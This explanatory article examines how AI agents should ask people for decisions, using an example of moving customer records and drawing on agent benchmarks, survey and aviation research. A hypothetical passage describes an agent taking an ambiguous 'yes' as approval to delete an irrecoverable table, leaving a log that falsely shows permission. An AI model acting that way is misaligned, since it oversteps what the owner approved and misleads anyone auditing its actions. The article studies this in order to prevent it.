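# How AI agents should ask humans for decisions: one decision per question, proposed defaults, and repeating unanswered questions

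## What an agent's question to a human consists of

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, for example by editing files, running commands, searching databases or sending messages. The field has no agreed definition, but this one is close to the wording in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's Claude models. During a task, an agent faces choices that its instructions do not settle and that belong to the person it works for. A decision question asks that person to make such a choice. Much of what developers have written about these questions concerns coding agents, since software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool use that Anthropic sees among its outside customers.

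A chatbot's question causes little disruption because the user is at the screen and nothing has happened yet that anyone would need to undo. An agent's user may have left. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a turn is the stretch of work between the person's message and the agent's next stop. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in October 2025. Few people watch a terminal for that long, so it matters whether the agent asks a blocking question, which stops its work until the answer comes, or an asynchronous question, which stays open while the agent does work that does not depend on the answer. Either kind is called a pending question until someone answers it or the agent withdraws it.

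Wrong guesses also do more harm when an agent makes them, because the agent builds on its guess, whereas a reader can see a chatbot's wrong guess and correct it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each message from a person set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. If the agent guesses wrongly at the second of ten actions, the other eight may rest on the mistake. The paper also found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. These shares are rough because a model sorted the decisions by reading transcripts, but they suggest that an agent should expect to need its human mostly to decide what to do, and much less to decide how.

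### Moving a firm's customer records

Suppose the owner of a small firm tells an agent to move the customer records from an old database to a new system, then goes off to serve customers. The instruction leaves four decisions open: whether to merge duplicate records or keep them, which of the new system's accepted date formats to use, whether to delete or archive the old table after the move, and whether to email the customers about the change.

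Mistakes over these four would not be equally easy to undo. An agent can rewrite a column of dates in minutes. Merged records are harder to separate, a deleted table may be impossible to recover, and nobody can take back a sent email. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the agent actions in its sample appeared irreversible, and gave an email to a customer as an example.

### Permission prompts and decision questions

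A permission prompt asks the human to allow or refuse one specific action, for example, "May I run this command, which deletes the old customer table?" OpenAI calls this an "approval request" in the glossary for its coding agent, Codex. A decision question would be "Should I delete the old table or archive it?" With the permission prompt, the agent has already chosen deletion, so the human will consider archiving the table only if they think of it themselves.

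Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers who build applications on Claude's agent software, includes a sample in which this happens. The agent asks permission to delete some files. The reply blocks the deletion and says the user would rather compress the files into an archive. The user has answered a decision question that the agent never asked, and could do so only because they read the command before it ran.

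Permission prompts and decision questions also differ in who can answer them. Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists shell commands and file edits among the actions that need permission in manual mode. On most individual and team plans, though, Claude Code now starts in an "auto" mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts requests into allowed and not allowed) answers most permission prompts in the person's place. A classifier can flag a deletion that looks dangerous or goes beyond the instructions, but it has no information that the owner wants the old table kept until the accounts are done. As software answers more permission prompts, decision questions make up a larger share of what humans are still asked.

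Questions that offer a choice or seek clarification may already make Claude Code stop more often than requests for approval do. Anthropic found that when the agent ended its own turn, 35% of stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval before acting. Claude classified the reasons for stopping. The count covers completed turns, so it probably misses permission prompts that come up during a turn.

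### Facts to look up and decisions to ask about

An agent can find out much of what it does not know without asking. OpenAI's *Improve plan mode prompt*, a revision of the instructions that Codex follows when it plans before changing anything, separates discoverable facts from preferences and tradeoffs. The agent must search the likely places for a fact before asking about it. It may then ask only if it finds several plausible candidates, if it finds nothing and cannot proceed without the missing detail, or if the uncertainty turns out to be about what the person wants. It should ask early about preferences, which it cannot discover by searching. An earlier version, OpenAI's *prompt*, gives examples of facts the agent can find itself, such as which configuration file sets a particular duration, and warns against silently assuming a preference when several approaches would work.

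The dates in the customer records involve both a fact the agent can check and a choice for the owner. Whether 03/04/2021 in the old table means March or April is a fact. The agent can settle it by looking down the column for an entry like 03/25/2021, which makes sense only with the month first. The owner chooses which format the new system should use, though the firm's invoices may show which one fits. The agent can also check whether another program still reads from the old table. The result doesn't settle whether to delete or archive the table, but it belongs in the question because it will help the owner choose better.

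An agent sometimes needs information that only the human has, such as a password. In Anthropic's count, requests for missing credentials or access made up 12% of Claude Code's stops. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, gives models a description of when to use its question tool. It lists reasons to ask, such as needing information that only the user can provide or having to choose between several valid approaches. It also advises against asking in some cases, such as when the agent can answer the question from context or the decision would hardly affect the outcome.

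### The parts of one question

Claude Code asks questions through a tool named AskUserQuestion. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, describes in Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* how the team developed it. Claude could already ask in plain text, but answering felt slower than necessary. The team first added a list of questions to the tool Claude uses to present a finished plan. This confused the model, which had to present a plan and ask about it at the same time, with no rule for handling answers that contradicted the plan. Next, the team told Claude to write its questions in a fixed text format that the program could turn into buttons. Claude usually followed the format, but sometimes it added sentences, dropped options or abandoned the structure. The team then created a separate tool, which Claude can call at any point, and the questions became reliably structured. The account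 is based on the designers' impressions and includes no measurements.

Anthropic documents four fields for each question. The last column below fills them in for the owner's dates.

| Field | What it holds | Limit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| question | The full text that the person reads | None given | Which date format should the new system use? |
| header | A short label | 12 characters | Date format |
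| options | The choices, each with a label and a description | Two to four | "Day first" (31/12/2026, as on your invoices); "Year first" (2026-12-31, sorts correctly in exports) |
| multiSelect | Whether the person may pick more than one | True or false | False |

The label names the choice, and the description can explain its consequences. Applications can also turn on previews, small mock-ups that help people choose between, for example, two page layouts. The application is supposed to add an "Other" entry below the agent's options and pass on whatever the person types there, since the question has no field for free text.

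One call can hold one to four questions, so the owner's four choices would just fit. A round is a set of questions asked in one call, none of which depends on the answer to another. The format sets the structure of a question, but the agent is responsible for its quality. An agent can still write a compound question, which asks for two or more decisions but invites a single answer ("Should I merge the duplicates and archive the old table?"). The format also has no separate field for a recommended option, so an agent that recommends one must say so in the wording.

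Other developers use nearly the same design. Google's *Ask User Tool*, for its Gemini CLI agent, also allows one to four questions with two to four options each. It limits the header to 16 characters and adds open-text and yes-or-no questions. *Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 2)* (Tzolov, 2026) presents a Java version that is openly modelled on Claude Code's and works with models from several companies. Because of this borrowing, the similarity is weak evidence that the limits are right, and neither Anthropic nor Google explains the limit of four.

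### From the model to the screen and back

When the agent reaches the dates, its language model cannot display anything on a screen, so it writes a tool call, which consists of the name AskUserQuestion and a block of structured text with the fields filled in. The program that runs the model's tools passes this call to a function supplied by the application's developer and halts the agent until the function returns. Permission requests go to the same function, so it must first check the tool's name to determine whether to show a list of options or an allow-or-deny prompt.

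The sample application in Anthropic's guide runs in a terminal. It prints the header and the question on one line and the numbered options underneath, each label followed by its description. When the owner types 1, the code looks up the first option's label, "Day first". It then returns the original questions and a record of answers that pairs the full text of each question with the chosen label. The model reads this record and continues where it stopped.

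Typed answers reach the agent by the same route, with the person's own words in place of a label, but a small programming choice can change what the agent learns. Suppose the owner answers the question about duplicates with "1, but ask me about the Hendersons". The Python version of the guide's sample code cannot read the second half as a number, so it passes on the whole sentence. The TypeScript version discards the second half and returns only the label of option 1, so the agent never receives the request about the Hendersons, and nothing in the answer shows that a condition is missing.

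A person may also want to say something else instead of answering any of the questions. A newer edition of Anthropic's guide explains that applications can now send the model such a general reply in place of the answers. Claude Code relays typed text in neutral wording, so that the agent follows what the person wrote even if they asked it to wait or to explain first.

### How asking goes wrong

Instead of asking, an agent can guess without telling the owner. It might merge duplicate customer records because one record per customer looks tidier, and the owner finds out when a customer complains. Tzolov's main argument for a question tool is that it reduces rework, since undoing each wrong assumption takes time. Sometimes the agent cannot ask. Anthropic does not offer AskUserQuestion to subagents, the helpers that a main agent starts for part of a job, and a developer who restricts an agent's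 tools can remove it by accident by forgetting to list it. A subagent that finds the duplicates can report them in its final result or decide for itself what to do with them.

An agent can also stall, because the function that waits for the owner's answer may have no time limit. By default, Claude Code keeps a question open until someone answers it, although users can set a limit. For example, the owner might come back after two hours to find that the agent asked about date formats in the third minute and has not moved any records, even though it could have copied the names and addresses without an answer.

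An agent can also ask so many questions that people stop reading them. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic describes how much users dislike it when the agent finishes two parts out of five and asks whether to continue. LangChain rules out such questions by telling the model to use its judgment instead of asking for simple yes-or-no confirmations. Inattention is harder to document than annoyance, and the nearest figures concern permission prompts. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with all actions approved automatically about 20% of the time, and that this share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this mainly as growing trust. It notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, which suggests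 that they are still paying attention. But some of them may have switched to automatic approval because they were tired of pressing "allow", and usage counts don't separate these users from those who trust the agent.

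## When an answer is worth the interruption

When a choice belongs to the human, an agent can still guess instead of asking, and sometimes it should. A wrong guess costs the time it takes to repair. A question costs the time the person spends reading it, thinking and answering, plus any time the agent loses while it waits. Four quantities are enough to compare the two:

- p, the chance that the agent's guess is wrong
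- e, the chance that the agent still gets the choice wrong after asking
- L, the cost of the error
- c, the cost of asking

Over many choices of the same kind, guessing costs p × L on average. Asking costs c every time, plus e × L for the errors that remain. The agent should therefore ask when c + e × L is smaller than p × L, which rearranges to:

(p − e) × L > c

The table applies this to two of the choices in the firm's customer records. The figures are invented, and the losses are in minutes of the owner's time.

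| | Merge or keep duplicates | Date format |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance that the guess is wrong | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| e, chance of error after asking | 0.05 | 0 |
| L, cost of the error | 120 | 10 |
| c, cost of asking | 5 | 5 |
| Average cost of guessing, p × L | 36 | 1 |
| Average cost of asking, c + e × L | 11 | 5 |

The agent should ask about the duplicates. For the dates, it should use the format on the firm's invoices without asking, and mention this when it reports back. For the duplicates, e is above zero because the owner may answer "merge them" without remembering a father and son who share a name and an address.

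Rough estimates are often good enough. Asking about the duplicates would still be worth it if p were only 0.1, or if the question took 25 minutes instead of five. Asking about the date format would be worth it only if the agent's guess were wrong more than half the time, or if a wrong format took more than 50 minutes to fix.

Whether a question is worth asking depends on the situation. If the duplicates question blocks the agent while the owner is out for two hours, and she needs the records by the time she returns, c is closer to 125 minutes than to five, and the agent does better to guess. If the agent can leave the question open and work on the names and addresses in the meantime, c is again about five minutes. L also grows as the agent builds more work on the guess.

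When nobody can undo an action, there is no repair time to measure, so L is the amount of work the owner would do to take the action back if she could. Suppose she would work 1,000 minutes to take back a mistaken email to all her customers. A five-minute question is then worth asking if it lowers the chance of that mistake by more than half a percentage point, so an agent can be right to ask even when it is nearly certain that she wants the email sent.

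The formula subtracts e from p because some answers don't help the agent. If the owner doesn't know whether her accountant still uses the old table, her reply will also be a guess, and e may be as high as p. Asking also doesn't help when the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer.

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) discusses a scheduling assistant that read a person's email and estimated how likely they were to want help with a meeting. The assistant then acted, asked first or left the person alone, depending on that probability and the benefits and drawbacks of each option.

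Developers' written rules for agents are similar but don't use algebra. LangChain advises against asking when the decision would hardly affect the outcome, which means L is small, or when the context already answers the question, which means p is small. OpenAI instructs agents to search for a fact before asking about it, which lowers p without using any of the human's time. An agent that follows these rules still has to judge how likely it is to be wrong and how much that would matter.

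### What asking gains in tests

Most of the evidence on how much an answer helps comes from programming tasks in which a simulated user, played by a language model, answers the agent's questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects, each with tests that check whether a proposed fix works. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a short summary that left out much of the detail. Agents received either the full report, only the summary, or the summary and the chance to question a simulated user who had the full report. GPT-4o also played this user and was instructed to answer only from the report, or to say it did not have the information if the report lacked the answer.

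All six models solved significantly more problems when they could ask questions than when they had only the summary. The largest relative improvement was 74%, which would take an agent from solving 20 problems in a hundred to about 35. No model did as well as it did with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, at 89% of its full-report result, while Deepseek-v2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

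The test probably made questions look more valuable than they would be in ordinary work. The summaries left out more code and error messages than real vague reports do. The simulated user knew which files needed changing, which the person who reports a bug often doesn't. The researchers also required the models to ask questions in this part of the test, because without that instruction they almost never did. However, some models may have seen these problems during training, which would let them guess details missing from the summaries and make questions look less valuable. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect this of Qwen 3 Coder, which relied on its own knowledge to fill gaps.

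Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, used a similar set of shortened problems to test whether it helps to separate the decision to ask from the work. In their system, one agent reads and edits the code while another watches for missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this pair solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post that summarises the paper's June revision, gives comparison figures of 54.8% with no questions and 70.4% with full instructions.

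These rates give a rough estimate of the questions' value. Asking cut the failure rate from 45.2% to 30.6%, so p − e was about 0.15. Asking could hardly have cut it further, because the agent failed almost 30% of the tasks even when it had all the information. According to the same post, the pair asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks, about three each time, or roughly two per task overall. If each question took a person five minutes, asking would save time overall only if a failed task wasted more than about 70 minutes. A bug in a widely used product could easily waste that much time, but a fault in a small script probably wouldn't.

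The pair also seems to have skipped questions on the right tasks. On those where it asked nothing, it solved 76.9%, compared with 77.6% for the agent that could not ask, so not asking barely lowered its success rate. When the researchers ran the same system with the model Kimi K2.6, it also solved 69.4% of the tasks, but it asked questions on 87% of them, nearly nine each time. A benchmark that counts only solved tasks would rank the two systems as equals, though the Kimi system asks the user more than three times as many questions.

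Clarification brings much larger gains when the task is small and the result depends on the missing detail. Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, made the instructions for short programming problems less clear, for example by replacing "sort" with "organize". GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting and in which order, while CodeLlama-70B assumed an order and wrote the program. The blog post reports that models passed 8.9% of the unclear problems on their first attempt and 89% of the clarified ones. It recommends telling agents never to guess when the code and documentation are unclear, because it says guessing fails 91% of the time on ambiguous tasks. But that rate was measured on problems that researchers had altered to make guesses fail. An agent that applied it to the customer records would set p at 0.91 for the date format, even though the invoices on file already indicate which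 format to use.

### Judging when to ask

The formula is only useful to an agent that can tell when it is likely to be wrong. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each agent either the full report or the summary and let it choose whether to ask. They also varied how strongly the instructions encouraged asking, from telling the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear to telling it that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often each model failed to ask when it had only the summary, and how often it asked needlessly when it had the full report.

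| Model | Failed to ask, mild | Asked needlessly, mild | Failed to ask, strong | Asked needlessly, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

For most of these models, stronger wording had more effect on how often they asked than on how well they chose when to ask. Llama 3.1 went from asking about half the time to asking nearly always, whether or not anything was missing. Deepseek-v2 asked less when the instructions pressed it to ask more, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the study covered only the first three turns, so an agent that noticed a gap later would count as having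 missed it. Even so, a developer who adds "ask if anything is unclear" to an agent's instructions cannot assume that the agent will get better at choosing when to ask.

Newer models still have this problem. *CONTRA* (2026) tests coding agents built on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and finds that methods that leave the choice of questions to the model often miss necessary ones. CONTRA's own method collects many possible questions, then filters them. With the same limit of five questions, it chose better than the three methods it was compared with, for all four agents. The filter aims to keep questions whose answers would change what the program does, which is close to testing whether p − e is above zero.

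Agents may be no better at taking the size of the error into account. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five configurations of the coding agents OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on 69 families of tasks in running live software systems, based on real incidents. The tasks varied in how clearly the instruction identified the thing to act on and in how much an action could affect (the "blast radius"). Agents acted on the wrong thing mainly because the target was unclear, and cues about the blast radius only weakly affected their behaviour. An agent that followed the formula would become more cautious as L rose, even if p stayed the same.

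The quality of an agent's questions also depends on what it does before asking. In the Ambig-SWE test, Claude Sonnet 4 usually explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder, when required to interact, asked roughly six questions immediately, including some about details it could have found in the code. The two models gained nearly the same amount of new information, by the researchers' measure. When the simulated user told Qwen which files to change, the model often searched for them anyway, which wasted the user's effort.

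### Questions that miss the gap

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents ask about. The agents worked in a web browser on 74 tasks, such as finding information for a trip or sending a job offer on a replica of a hiring site. A simulated user with a profile, such as a retired person on a modest income, rewrote each task in their own words and answered the agent's questions. The rewritten requests often left out requirements. On average, nine models met 69% of the requirements when given the original instruction and 44% when given the rewritten one.

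The agents asked 609 questions. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about one the user had already stated and 23% weren't about a requirement at all. GPT-6 Astra asked the most questions, 158, but only 15% of them were about a requirement the user had left out. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which asked 65, the share was 42%.

Not all of the 53% were wasted. Some simulated users had asked to review the work before the agent submitted anything. On tasks that involved an action, the agents asked these users a question in 78% of cases, mostly to confirm. The owner of the firm might well want the agent to confirm before it sends an email, even though she has already said that she wants it sent. The split also depends on a language model's labels of which requirements each user had raised. Two human annotators agreed with those labels in 85% and 88% of cases, but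 much of that agreement could be due to chance because the model marked most requirements as raised.

A well-aimed question didn't always fix the problem either. On tasks that involved finding information, the agents met the omitted requirement in only 10 of the 33 cases in which they had asked about it, which puts e at about 0.7. They met the same requirements 61% of the time when the original instruction stated them. On tasks that involved an action, they met the requirement in 14 of the 20 cases in which they had asked. These samples are small, but the results fit the wider pattern in the study. In about 60% of the runs that scored lower than those with the original instruction, the agent had acted on what the user said and still got something wrong, so more questions would not have given it any information it lacked.

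Li and colleagues then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. It asked 2.4 questions per task and took about nine more steps, but its score on the rewritten requests went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could be due to chance. On action tasks where the agent already had the complete original instruction, the score fell from 0.583 to 0.472. There were only 36 of these tasks, and five went from pass to fail while one went from fail to pass. In all five, the simulated user answered with a condition that was not in the task, such as the wrong year, and the agent followed it.

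So e can be higher than p, and then asking does harm even if the interruption is no burden. How often this happens with real people is uncertain, because 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that the task did not contain. If the firm's owner adds a condition to her answer, she is probably telling the agent something true about what she wants, and the agent is right to follow it. In the test, the condition was made up, and the scoring program marked the agent down for following it. Li and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 451 people replaced the simulated users in a different benchmark. The simulated users had been wordier and more polite than the people, and had given more complete information at the start. Real requests may therefore leave more to ask about than these tests suggest, and real answers may be shorter and harder to interpret.

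### How answering a question changes the review

In the formula, a question burdens the person only until they answer it. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a later effect in *Is That Clear?*. They recruited 180 people through Prolific, a site for finding study participants, and gave each three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a group dinner. Half sent a request to an AI assistant and received a recommendation. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences. The researchers had written the questions and recommendations in advance with the help of language models, so they could control which errors each person saw.

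Every decision had three parts, each combining a fixed requirement with a preference that the assistant could ask about. For a smart lock, one requirement was installation within a week, and the assistant could ask whether the participant would install the lock or have someone else do it. Each person received three recommendations, one correct and two that each broke one requirement. A faulty recommendation might be for a lock that the participant could install themselves, as they wanted, but that took two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the error by checking the recommendation against the list of requirements, which stayed on the screen.

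| | Without questions | After questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged, all recommendations | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct ones | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, faulty ones | 39% | 52% |
| Named the error in a written request | 38% | 30% |
| Later reported having noticed the error | 50% | 40% |

Zheng and colleagues estimated that people who had answered questions spent 23% less time reviewing, after adjusting for differences between people and scenarios. The differences in acceptance were also statistically significant, but those in the last two rows were not. The study therefore shows that people who had answered questions accepted more faulty recommendations, but not whether they noticed fewer errors. Some participants accepted a faulty part even though they later reported having seen the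 problem.

The effect was strongest on the topics the assistant had asked about. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation unchanged when the error was in one of those topics, and they named the error in 23% of cases. When the error was in the topic the questions had left out, 43% accepted the recommendation unchanged, and they named the error in 37% of cases. The assistant had always followed the preference the person had just given, and the error concerned a different requirement of the same part. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treated a topic as settled once they had discussed it, or that a recommendation seemed well considered because it visibly reflected their answer. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

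Part of the drop in scrutiny was harmless. Requests for changes based on personal taste fell from 19% to 11%, presumably because the recommendation already suited the person better. People who answered questions also felt better understood and more satisfied. Their trust in the assistant was not measurably higher, but they reported less need to double-check its plans.

An agent moving customer records could run into the same problem. Suppose the owner's instructions say to keep closed accounts separate, and the agent asks her what to do with duplicates. She tells it to merge them and keep the newest address. The agent keeps the newest addresses but merges some closed accounts into open ones. If she behaves like the participants in the study, she is less likely to send the work back than if the agent had never asked.

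The formula can take this in with one more term. Let r be the chance that the finished work contains some other error, k the increase in the chance that the person lets it through because they answered a question, and M the cost of that error. The agent should then ask when:

(p − e) × L > c + r × k × M

The rise from 39% to 52% gives a rough value of 0.13 for k. With r at 0.2 and M at 120 minutes, the extra term is about three minutes. This raises the right-hand side for the duplicates question from five minutes to eight, still far below the 30 on the left. The term matters more when the two sides were already close, or when the other error would waste a lot of time. If M were 1,200 minutes, the right-hand side would be about 36 minutes, and asking would not be worthwhile under the formula.

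Staying silent would be a poor way to avoid that drawback, because the agent would still have a 30% chance of handling the duplicates wrongly. Making r or k smaller would be better. Zheng and colleagues propose that an assistant check its own work more carefully on the topics it has asked about, since people are least likely to catch errors there. For instance, the agent could search the merged records for closed accounts before reporting back, which would take none of the owner's time. The researchers also suggest that the assistant show which requirements it has checked and which it has only assumed, or ask the person to compare the result with a particular requirement. They have not tested any of these remedies.

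The value of 0.13 is also uncertain for agents that work on longer tasks. The participants read recommendations of about 200 words and were not affected by the results. The researchers rewarded careful answers but did not mention errors. An owner whose customer records are at stake may check more thoroughly than the participants did. She may also check less thoroughly, because thousands of changed records are far more to inspect than three paragraphs beside a list of requirements.

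## Why each question should hold one decision

An agent that puts two decisions into one question can learn little from the answer, even if it asks about the right things. Suppose the agent moving the firm's customer records asks the owner, "Should I merge the duplicates and delete the old table?" She may want both actions, only the merge, only the deletion, or neither, but this compound question leaves room for only one answer. The table shows what she would reply in each case, depending on whether she is answering the whole question or only half of it.

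| What the owner wants | Reply to the whole question | Reply about the duplicates only | Reply about the table only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge duplicates, delete table | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Merge duplicates, keep table | No | Yes | No |
| Leave duplicates, delete table | No | No | Yes |
| Leave duplicates, keep table | No | No | No |

She might reply "yes" with any of three of the four intentions, and the same is true of "no". If the agent takes "yes" as consent to both actions, it may delete a table she wanted to keep. "No" is less harmful if the agent then does nothing, but it may leave the agent without a decision on the duplicates. "Go ahead" is even vaguer, because she may only want the agent to get on with the move.

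Survey researchers call a question double-barrelled when it asks about two things but allows only one answer. Hillerns and Lei, who work on surveys at the University of Massachusetts Medical School, give the example of a yes-or-no question about whether a training session had a convenient time and location. Someone who liked the time but not the location can't answer accurately. A survey researcher who notices the problem can drop the question before drawing conclusions, but an agent usually acts on the reply at once.

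### Compound questions without an "and"

A question can also assume a decision that the human may not have made. "Should I delete the old table today or on Friday?" assumes that the owner wants to delete the table. If she would rather archive it, she has to object to the question instead of answering it. If she is in a hurry, she may pick Friday because it sounds safer, and the agent will then treat the deletion as approved.

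In conversation, a speaker can often add a missing option to a question before the other person answers. *Multi-unit questions in institutional interactions* (Linell, Hofvendahl and Lindholm, 2003) describes a doctor who asked a patient whether she used alcohol, much or a little. The patient, who hardly drank, leaned forward, opened her mouth and breathed out audibly. The doctor then added "or not at all" and asked how she would put it. An agent gets no such signal while writing a question, so it has to think of the missing option beforehand.

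A negated question can get an ambiguous answer even if it holds only one decision. If the agent asks, "Should I not merge the duplicates?", the owner might type "no" to mean either "no, don't merge them" or "no, you should merge them", and "yes" is just as ambiguous.

A permission prompt can also contain decisions. Suppose the agent asks, "May I run the import script? It merges duplicates and emails all customers when it finishes." If the owner presses "allow", she approves the command along with two decisions she may not have thought about. If she refuses, the agent doesn't know whether she objects to the merging, the email or the timing. If a classifier answers the prompt for her, as Claude Code's auto mode often does, she never sees either decision.

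### How the mistake stays hidden

Suppose the owner is between two customers when she reads the question about the duplicates and the old table. The duplicates have annoyed her for months, so she notices that part and types "yes". The agent takes this as approval of both actions. It merges the records, checks that the new system works and deletes the old table. Its final report lists the deletion as approved, but she only skims it because she remembers approving the work. A month later, her accountant asks for a column of old payment notes that the new system had no place for.

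The log contains a question about deleting the table, followed by "yes", so a person or program checking whether the agent had permission would conclude that it did.

In the formula for when to ask, the compound question may have made e, the chance of error after asking, higher than p, the chance that the agent's own guess is wrong. Without asking, a cautious agent would probably have left the old table alone, because the table couldn't be restored. The "yes" didn't show what the owner wanted done with the table, but it removed the agent's reason for caution.

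### Evidence from surveys

Survey experiments are the closest match to an agent's question because people read the text and choose from fixed answers. *Double Barreled Questions* (Menold, 2020) reports two randomized experiments that compared double-barrelled questions with versions that kept only one of the two parts. The versions differed in their average answers and in how those answers related statistically to the attitude or trait being measured. At least one of the single-part versions measured it more accurately than the double-barrelled version. Menold concludes that people may think about one part and disregard the other.

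People answered the double-barrelled questions as quickly as the single ones, and sometimes faster. If owners behave the same way, an application can't detect a confusing question by looking for slow answers.

Other survey research found no benefit from splitting. *Don't Keep It Too Simple* reports an experiment with a personality questionnaire of 60 short statements. Experts rewrote 55 of them, cutting 29 to a single part and simplifying the language of the other 26. The analysis covered 2,234 people in the United States and Britain, who each received either the original or the simplified version. The original and simplified versions were about equally reliable, averaging 0.86 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 means that the statements in a group measure the same thing with perfect consistency. The original fitted the intended structure of personality traits better. Results were similar for the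 564 people with the least education, whom the simpler wording was supposed to help most.

The experts shortened one of the original statements, "Can be cold and uncaring", to "Can be cold". The two adjectives describe nearly the same trait, and the second makes the first clearer. Attending to only one of them does little harm, especially since the questionnaire combines twelve statements into each main score. Merging duplicates and deleting a table, by contrast, are separate actions, and a single reply decides both. The paper suggests that earlier studies of double-barrelled questions may disagree because some of the questions had similar parts and others did not. Its own experiment can't isolate the effect of splitting, since the experts also reworded statements that had only one part.

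These experiments give a reason to split questions whose parts could have different answers, but they don't measure how often an owner would approve a deletion by mistake. An owner whose records are at stake may read more carefully than a survey respondent, who risks nothing by misreading an item.

### Several questions in one turn of talk

Professionals whose work involves asking questions often put several into one turn. Linell and colleagues studied about 18 hours of recorded Swedish talk from court trials, police interviews, welfare offices, maternity care and consultations with fibromyalgia patients. They found 374 turns in which a question came with at least one other question or a statement, about 16% of all turns in which the professionals asked something.

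Conversation researchers have observed that people usually deal with the last question first. In one of the police interviews, an officer asked a suspect what kind of jobs he had had, then whether he had been with his present employer the whole time. He said "yes", which directly answered only the second question. But a witness who was asked to tell the court where he was, where he was standing and what he had seen started with the first point and went on to the others. Linell and colleagues connect this with the prosecutor's request for an account. The witness's reply could also cover all three points, which a "yes" could not have done.

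Most turns in the study weren't compound questions in the sense used here. Speakers most often asked a broad question and then narrowed it, as an agent might by writing, "What about the duplicates? Should I merge them?" The owner has only one decision to make there, and the first question introduces the topic of the second.

Extra questions of this kind can even help. In *Asking more than one question in one turn in oral examinations*, Skovholt, Solem and colleagues (2021) analysed videos of oral exams in Norwegian secondary schools. When examiners asked several questions in one turn, the extra ones gave candidates hints and steered them towards adequate answers. But candidates typically answered only the last question if other talk separated the questions.

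An agent might separate its questions in the same way, for example by asking about the duplicates, reporting progress for two paragraphs and then asking about the old table. Unlike a candidate in an oral exam, the owner could scroll back to the earlier question, but she would first have to notice that she hadn't answered it. Both studies describe patterns in speech, and neither measured how often a partial answer led to a wrong decision.

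### What pilots repeat back

Researchers can count misunderstandings in air traffic control because pilots are expected to repeat important instructions aloud. Controllers listen to this "readback" and correct mistakes. In *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009) analysed 51 hours of radio traffic from five American control centres that handle aircraft between airports. They counted the topics, such as altitude, heading or radio frequency, in each of 4,261 controller messages, then compared each message with the pilot's reply.

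Of the 3,799 readbacks, 4.0% contained a wrong or transposed item, such as "two four zero" for "two three zero". Most of the others that the researchers classed as faulty only left out a standard word such as "point". Wrong and transposed items became more common as the number of topics in a message rose, but the correlation was weak, at 0.14, so the number of topics accounted for only about 2% of the variation. The increase began at two topics according to the report's summary, but above two according to its results section, so the threshold is uncertain. About 84% of messages had one topic, and fewer than 2% had three or more.

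The partial readbacks, which the report describes as replies to only one of two or more instructions, are more relevant to compound questions. The report's percentages imply that pilots gave a partial readback to about 7% of messages that contained only instructions, most of which had a single topic. The share was about 38% when a message combined an instruction with an altimeter setting (the air pressure pilots need to measure altitude correctly). Some pilots may have left out the setting on purpose, since the official guidance cited in the report mentions only altitudes and headings. The controller still could not tell from a partial reply whether the pilot had heard the rest. Another 126 replies were only an acknowledgement such as "roger", which has the same weakness as the owner's "go ahead".

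Prinzo's related study of traffic near airports, *The computation and effects of air traffic control message complexity*, found that message length affected readbacks only during approach, when pilots are preparing to land. The Flight Safety Foundation (1998) describes a controlled test in which the complexity and format of recorded clearances both affected how well experienced airline pilots remembered them.

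Much of the aviation evidence may not apply to written questions, because pilots have to remember a spoken message while they fly, and the owner can reread a written one. The evidence also doesn't support a strict limit of one topic per message. Prinzo and colleagues recommend at most three, with route clearances sent separately. But a pilot can confirm each of three instructions by repeating them in turn, while a compound question leaves the owner room for only one confirmation.

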